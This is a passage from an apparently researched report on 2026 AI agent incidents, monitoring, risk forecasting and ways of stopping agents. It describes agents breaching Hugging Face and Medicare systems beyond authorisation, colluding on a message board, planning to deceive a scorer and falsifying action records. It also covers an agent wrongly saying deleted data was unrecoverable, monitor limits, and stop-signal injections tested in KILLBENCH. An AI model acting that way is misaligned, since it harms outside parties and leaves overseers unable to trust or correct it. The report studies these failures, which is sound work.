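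Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved only after its security tool raised an alert about the package server at 12:03 on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. Responders started shutting down the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a precautionary pause within 30 minutes, which OpenAI now expects, might have prevented that.

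By this time, stopping was much more expensive than stopping one evaluation in June would have been. OpenAI blocked the evaluation, shut down the research model and models derived from it, and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of the incident. The run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

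### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained to be persistent, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

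Within hours, agents found a way to work out the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

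This is runaway behaviour because the agents continued after they had what they needed, and nothing in the process alerted them to this or stopped them.

Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The transcripts contradict early reports such as Fortune (2026), which wrote that the models were just completing a task and might not have regarded their conduct as cheating.

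The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's account emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records, though they did not check the classifications closely. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have satisfied an agent that mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

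Some agents refused to take part, and a few restrained others. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. But restraint was rare and did not always last. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". No agent told a human what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. A company therefore cannot count on its agents to report each other, even when hundreds of them can see the problem.

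The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, supplying about 5% of the agents. The investigators caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so they did not check the company's claims about its monitors.

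The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether agents managed to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified the results of some actions. The cases they noticed were small tests, apparently aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, and the preparations for them remained visible. Still, an operator should be careful about a monitor that relies only on the record of an agent's actions.

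### Would a monitor have caught it?

OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company says that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and "paged our security team more than a day before" the breach. The breach began early on 11 July, so staff would have received the page by early on 10 July. By then the agents had written openly about cheating, and even those that planned to falsify their actions seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning.

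In the same documents, OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection rate for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. How much this weakens the claim about the page depends on whether the system now deployed includes that improvement, which OpenAI does not say. It mentions the improvement when explaining how it searched old training and evaluation runs, but makes the claim when describing the deployed system.

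Recognising an incident that a monitor's developers have already studied is a low bar. The result would be much more impressive if they had not studied it, but the test would still not be entirely fair, because OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after July, and the people doing that work knew what had happened. The incident also cannot serve as a fresh test of later versions, because by October OpenAI was listing recorded incidents among the tests it uses to evaluate and improve its monitors.

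OpenAI's auto-review system, which it already offered to customers, provides better evidence. The system has a second model check any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This result is less likely to reflect hindsight because OpenAI did not build the tool around this incident, but the company did not report how often it would have flagged legitimate hacking in the same evaluation.

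An alert also has to lead to a stop. On 27 June an alert reached the right people, who understood it fairly well and let the run continue. A second alert on 10 July might have led to the same decision unless OpenAI had changed its rules in between.

The incident is weaker evidence than it first appears for the objection that nobody can foresee catastrophe from internal signals. The monitor would have had to recognise the unauthorised messages and internet access that came before the breach and made worse trouble likely, rather than predict the breach from the thoughts of a well-behaved agent. An ordinary security tool did something similar in June without reading the agents' reasoning. The incident therefore supports the premise that there is a recognisable early point, but it does not show that internal signals are necessary to find it.

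Chains of thought may also become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write in the chain of thought. Improvements in basic training made models better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

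### The hundredfold difference

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model doing ExploitGym tasks would compromise infrastructure outside the task. With the standing instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products, it did so less than a hundredth as often as with the sparse setup used for research models. This fits the laboratory shutdown tests, in which clear instructions removed most of the resistance.

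This is a striking result for such a simple measure, although OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" fall by this much. The measure might not have prevented the attack. A hundredth of 1,200 agents is still 12, and it took only one to start the message board that the others joined. But 12 agents would have had far less help from each other, so the real effect could have been more than a hundredfold. Tests of one agent at a time cannot measure this.

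OpenAI had a reason for leaving these protections out, since a test of maximum ability is less informative if the model holds back. But that reason does not apply to monitors, which can run without changing what the agent does, and a company needs monitors most when it runs an evaluation with the safeguards off.

### Other incidents

An agent can also finish an intrusion before anyone could respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there.

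OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

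Faster reporting would have let Australia fix the weakness sooner, but it would not have stopped the agent. The failed attempt at the first institute was the useful warning. A harness that suspended web access after an agent tried to get past a restriction might have prevented the second attempt, though the agent would not have finished its report on medical spending.

Investigators can learn more from an incident when they can run it again. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. The institute says no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a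 real person who had no part in the test did not make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

This counts against the view that agents do harm only because they think everything is a simulation. It also means that a model's stated opinion of an action is an unreliable sign of whether someone needs to stop it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests.

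Anthropic's review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

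Anthropic described the impact as minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Such a broad response to minor harm makes sense when it causes little disruption. However, the suspension came too late to protect the websites concerned, and a company could hardly cut off internet access for a product that customers use to search the web.

The most common costly failure for businesses is simpler, with an agent deleting live data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between test and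 live databases. Nine months later, PocketOS lost its data in much the same way with a different agent, so this known and inexpensive precaution had not spread very far.

In another case, a company stopped a model in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff noticed failures that earlier tests had missed and paused access. They then wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sessions and restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Evidently, the company could stop a model on early evidence when staff were using it themselves, but failed to do so when thousands of copies were running in a test that nobody was monitoring.

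### The dispute over what the incidents prove

These incidents can be read as failures of security and governance. In the Hugging Face case, agents shared login credentials, a service with undiscovered flaws separated them from the internet, and the company's best monitors were in use elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the case mainly as a question of whether testing environments and internal safeguards can keep up with more capable models. OpenAI accepts much of this. It admits weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs and calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

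The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company understands it has a problem but wrongly thinks the problem is mostly prosaic. The record gives him some support, because bad security does not explain why so many agents tried to get out. Agents set up a message board in May and another in July, within about a day of starting work on a clean server, so the circumstances that led to this cannot have been very rare. Agents also got round restrictions in the Medicare breach and the Anthropic cases, neither of which depended on that server.

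Still, the security reading is right about what to fix first. Better isolation would have helped whatever the agents' motives were, and OpenAI could have stopped the training runs in May, or the evaluations in June and July, with the tools it already had. It lacked a rule for when staff should do so and a person clearly responsible for deciding. Those tools also had gaps. OpenAI did not completely block new runs until 20 July, and on 29 July it found another version of the research model's family still in use. The incident therefore supports practising with existing controls more than building an elaborate new kill switch.

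None of these cases shows how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary system under which the company published six reports in September, covering the previous six months. The number of published incidents depends on how hard a company looks and what it chooses to disclose, so a company that reports nothing may have safer agents or may have looked less hard. Counting the agents within one incident does not help much. If 30,000 agents were running in July, the 1,200 on the message board would be 4% of them, but most joined because others were already there, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 1,200 independent ones.

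The incidents also fall well short of catastrophe. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and people regained control in every case, usually by ordinary means. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control, which extrapolates from what happened. The questions that OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done something much worse if it had seemed useful. The transcripts contain a little evidence of restraint. One agent realised that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's running machines and decided not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

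## How likely catastrophic behaviour is: forecasts, statistics and sceptics

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. People who think catastrophic behaviour is too unlikely to justify special stopping mechanisms can point to this record. It is stronger evidence the more tasks AI systems have done and the more closely those tasks resemble future ones.

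### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails dangerously in one task in a million, and the tasks are independent. The chance that a million tasks all go well is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance of at least one failure. A company whose agents do a million tasks a day would probably see a failure on the first day. If it had tested the agent on 1,000 tasks beforehand, it would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

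After 1,000 tests without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because an agent that fails that often would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, which is impractical if each one takes hours.

Real failures also tend to cluster, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. For a given average failure rate, clustering makes a million tasks less likely to include any failure, but a failure that does occur may involve hundreds of agents.

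### Projecting from tests to deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt will produce the bad behaviour. This gives more information than an ordinary test, which records only whether the prompt produced the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% nearly always gets a harmless answer, so an ordinary test would count it as safe.

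Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts most likely to trigger harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how likely the worst prompt in 100,000 is to trigger it when they have tested only 1,000. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
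2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the straight line means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.01% (10^−4) and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1% (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives 10^−2.25, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%. Repeating the step gives about 2% for the worst prompt in 100,000.

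The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger, which is usually worse in a safety test than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

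Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to loss of control. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or move its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing this bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad action the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that picking an answer in a questionnaire is very different from taking the action.

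The method could help operators pause a model before its first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability seen so far in live use and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. They did not test this use, and their longest projections covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

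### What the 2026 work on tail risks adds

Measuring a tiny probability by sampling takes thousands of answers to the same prompt. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues mostly measured how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which does not count other ways of giving the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. They collect answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the copy writes harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely from the original. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. The estimate is (100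 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

In tests on small open models, this method matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Testing only one answer per prompt can miss rare harmful behaviour. Olmo 3 7B complied with 0.3% of a set of harmful requests when researchers took only its most likely answer, but 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. Neutral rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A forecast therefore needs many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of their reworded requests gave a good forecast of the worst cases among the rest.

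The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harm. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that do not write a chain of thought. They describe how to extend it to long conversations, but an agent that does harm through a hundred individually harmless steps would be a much harder case.

### Behaviour that tests cannot reach

If a behaviour never has a measurable probability in tests, researchers have no trend line to extend, because the formula uses the logarithm of p and zero has no logarithm. A measured probability of zero might mean that the model would never behave that way, or that no test gave it a reason or an opportunity. Researchers cannot learn how often an agent would misuse control of a power grid from tests in which it edits spreadsheets.

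The forecast also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of prompts, and suggest using past conversations or a small trial release to keep the tests realistic. These measures help with ordinary differences between testing and use, but not with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of real tasks and none of the tasks it recognises as tests. A million recognisable tests would produce an estimated sabotage rate near zero, but the model would probably sabotage at least one of the first hundred or so real tasks.

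*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking the abilities a model would need before catastrophic or runaway behaviour was possible, such as copying itself or improving the software that runs it. These measurements show what a model could do, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from them also requires judging what the model would do and what access people will give it. People might also deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which no test of a model can forecast.

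### What the experts disagree about

Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. In their February 2026 report, they conclude that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities but pose no immediate risk of loss of control. They also find the evidence insufficient to tell whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk.

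Part of the reassurance has quickly become outdated. According to the report, agents reliably fail at longer tasks and cannot operate on their own for as long as these scenarios require, though the length of task they can manage has doubled about every seven months. By July, OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack over several days. The incident weakens the argument that agents are too limited to cause a loss of control, but people still regained control, so it doesn't show that such a loss is near.

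### How much the answers depend on the question

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of future AI advances. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

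In that paper, the audience of a public event at Harvard answered a similar question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%. People who attend such events are not typical, and the question had also changed to ask about "unimpeded" AI development and to offer ranges instead of a blank space for a number.

Language models' estimates vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers shouldn't count as 241 independent opinions. Their agreement may only reflect the number that people most often write down.

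The most recent large survey of forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. It covered AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting contests. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

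| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters have reason to take the rapid scenario seriously, because the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI had already outpaced most of their short-term expectations on benchmarks.

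Respondents to the May survey also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The causes they most often expected were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, neither of which requires an AI system to escape human control. Someone could therefore cite the experts as thinking that an AI disaster is likely or that it is very unlikely, depending on the size of the disaster.

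Another survey used a threshold for catastrophe between these two. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Assuming practical precautions, the experts put only 5 risks above 10%. Those precautions included much more than ways to stop AI systems, but the drop suggests that the experts think action can make these outcomes less likely.

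An open-ended question produces very different results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) or lost jobs (7%).

This is consistent with the 5% median in the other survey, because 3% is a share of people and 5% is a probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of serious misinformation could sensibly name misinformation rather than extinction. People answer the open question with what comes to mind first, while being asked for a probability makes them consider a possibility they might otherwise have ignored.

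Even one person's estimate can change with the definition of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of "doom" from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a figure that covered any way in which people might irreversibly spoil their future soon after building powerful AI. In an interview quoted in AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, Christiano gave 10–20% for an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

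Experienced survey designers can also misread their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented one answer as the probability of an outcome, although respondents had been asked to predict what others would conclude. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

Differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together on the same questions. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower.

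Track records do not settle which group to believe. In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they had done about equally well. Skill at such short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. The surveys are therefore good evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but they give little support to any particular estimate of it.

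### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like those before it, and argue that a new ability takes time to affect the economy because companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and making society resilient, and warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could do serious harm if that fear is mistaken.

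Kapoor and Narayanan updated the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They are concerned about the downsides of "extraordinary" measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. Each of these features raises the standard of proof for a measure but does not rule it out.

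Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that control at a single point would work for long. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI, however, are widely known, and by their account rivals can match the leading systems within months. They would rather spread defences across society.

This objection is strong against a worldwide kill switch, which would be a single point of control over a technology that many parties can build, and which governments would probably operate under emergency powers. It is much weaker against a spending limit or an approval step inside a company's own agent. These measures also act before any harm, but the burden falls on the company running the agent, and they bypass no democratic procedure. Thousands of companies with their own limits would also be a form of distributed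 defence.

The essay's forecast is also limited because it describes what its authors see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone can think that AI will most likely develop normally and still put the chance of disaster at 5%, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar criticism, and argues that events have already contradicted some of the essay's predictions about how well AI can forecast and persuade.

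Kapoor and Narayanan intend their predictions to be testable. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that many readers moved towards their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because one product is weak evidence about the course of a technology. By that standard, one alarming incident would not refute them either. Their argument would be seriously weakened if new abilities repeatedly had large effects without years of adoption, or if attackers became steadily more successful despite serious spending on defence.

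### Thorstad on the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad, who also questioned the shutdown theorems, challenges the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion, or singularity. Growth that keeps accelerating for a long time is unusual, so he wants strong evidence for it, and he thinks the idea's defenders have offered little.

He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If AI did 90% of research instantly but the other 10% was experiments that took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Large increases in computing power have also often produced much smaller gains in performance.

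To answer Thorstad, someone would have to show that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, after allowing for the extra money and chips that developers use each year. Fast progress on benchmarks is relevant, but it could come from either the earlier improvements or the extra resources. A tenfold increase in the speed of research would fall well short of a singularity, but it might still be too fast for safety reviewers.

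If Thorstad is right, the scenario in which AI designs its successors ever faster adds little to the argument for early interruption. The other scenarios do not depend on AI improving itself. A trading agent can bid up prices in seconds, and an agent can delete a company's records, without becoming more capable.

### Present failures and future ones

A third group of sceptics objects to the priority that catastrophic risk receives. The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about the future distracts from the discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights that AI already causes. Intelligibberish argues that spending on hypothetical superintelligence takes money away from work such as auditing a biased hiring program.

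Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. According to Intelligibberish, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas worried least. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments. Most of the experts (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

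A probability estimate cannot refute this objection, because someone could accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think the money should go to present harms. Supporters of the objection would have reason to change their minds if autonomous systems themselves began to cause severe harm, or if the same spending addressed both problems. Stopping mechanisms partly meet the second condition. An approval step that prevents an agent from deleting a customer database is useful today and might also prevent something much worse. But it does nothing about a biased hiring program, which can cause harm through a series of ordinary decisions.

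### What the 2026 incidents changed

Both of the main human surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face, as the researchers answered in 2023 and the forecasters finished in June 2026, a month before it. Commentators disagreed about what the attack showed. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argued that people who had dismissed such behaviour as speculation should now help to plan a response.

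The more surprising the incident would be if AI were not especially dangerous, the more it should change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI systems will eventually cause a catastrophe. If the incident is five times as likely on that view as on the alternative, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, and the probability rises to about 5%. If bad security would have produced the same incident in either case, the probability stays at 1%.

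The incident is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that large numbers of agents would knowingly exceed their instructions and attack an outside company. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably doubt this, but no longer can. Whether agents would do something far more destructive remains uncertain. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues had already written of mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The disagreement with sceptics is therefore now less about what agents can do than about how bad the consequences could get and which defences would work.

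### Whether a low probability defeats the argument

Under the stopping rule, a small chance of a large enough harm can justify a stop. The same reasoning applies to building the mechanism. The median expert's lowest figure is a 0.08% chance by 2030 that AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. That amounts to 640,000 deaths on average. A mechanism that removed 1% of the risk would save 6,400 lives on average, which would justify a considerable expense. The 1% is invented and is the weakest number in this calculation, because nobody has measured how much any mechanism would reduce the risk.

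Some advocates rely on the size of the stakes alone. AI Opinions quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wrote in 2023 that even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" is unacceptable. Taken literally, this would justify almost any precaution. It also gives no way to choose between precautions that conflict, because shutting AI systems down might have a tiny probability of causing a catastrophe too.

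Let q be the probability of catastrophe that a mechanism removes, m the probability of an equally bad catastrophe that it adds, H the harm and K the cost. The mechanism is worthwhile when

(q − m)H > K.

Suppose a switch that can turn off every large data centre lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8 in a million, but raises it by 10 in a million because someone might trigger the switch by mistake or seize it as a weapon. The switch then adds 2 in a million to the overall risk, and a larger H increases the expected harm. High stakes therefore cannot justify a mechanism whose own risks nobody has examined. If q is a guess that no evidence could correct, the same formula can be made to support any conclusion.

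Thorstad has also questioned how large the stakes are. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he assumes for the sake of argument that humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 20%, the expected future is worth four centuries of human life, and halving the risk for this century raises that to only four and a half. If the risk is 1%, halving it for this century raises the expected value from 99 centuries to 99.5, again a gain of half a century. Claims that the gain is astronomically larger need a further assumption, that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Half a century of everyone's lives is still an enormous amount, so his argument lowers the estimate of the stakes without making a modest precaution unreasonable.

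Many interruption mechanisms can be justified even if the chance of catastrophe is zero. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year to have someone confirm permanent deletions, and without the check it would have a 2% chance each year of a mistaken deletion costing $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the check pays for itself if it prevents more than half of such mistakes. A switch for the world's data centres has no comparable everyday benefit, so its advocates have to defend their estimates of both the risk of catastrophe and what the switch itself might do.

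## Stopping mechanisms in tests, company practice and law

The simplest way to stop an agent is to stop running its model, but only whoever runs the model can do that. If somebody else's agent attacks a website, the site's owner cannot do this and may not even know whose agent it is.

### Stopping somebody else's agent

A website's owner can add a stop signal, a passage of text meant to make an AI agent end its task. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested this with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts across eight scenarios, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning a shop's website for security weaknesses. The agents worked on practice websites, and the second page each one opened contained a stop signal.

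A run counted as a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it read the signal, before doing anything harmful. Some agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the signal, so the main measure leaves them out. If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 of the other 80 stop at the signal, the success rate is 50%.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of signal and also showed each one to an agent doing legitimate work. That agent completed 79% of its tasks when there was no signal.

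| Stop signal | Harmful agents stopped, on average | Legitimate tasks GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|
| A message, found by automated search, that leads the agent to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22% |
| A direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of text optimised on a different model | 3.7% | 48% |

Results for individual agents varied widely around the averages. One signal stopped an image-capable version of Grok 4.3 in 98% of runs. The signals worked much less well on agents set up to resist them, and the best had an average success rate of 16.4%. They are therefore better suited to agents that go wrong by accident than to agents deployed to do harm.

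Even these rates are upper limits, because the test ensured that every agent that had not already refused would read the signal, whereas a real agent might never open the right page. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once and did not measure whether the agents that continued achieved anything harmful.

The damage to legitimate work is a bigger problem. Without a signal, GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the harmful tasks, so a signal could prevent at most about 38 in every 100. The first signal in the table reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed by about 57 in every 100. Suppose a completed harmful task does 100 times as much damage as the loss of a legitimate one. Even if the signal stopped every harmful task, the website would benefit only if more than about 1.5% of its visiting agents were harmful.

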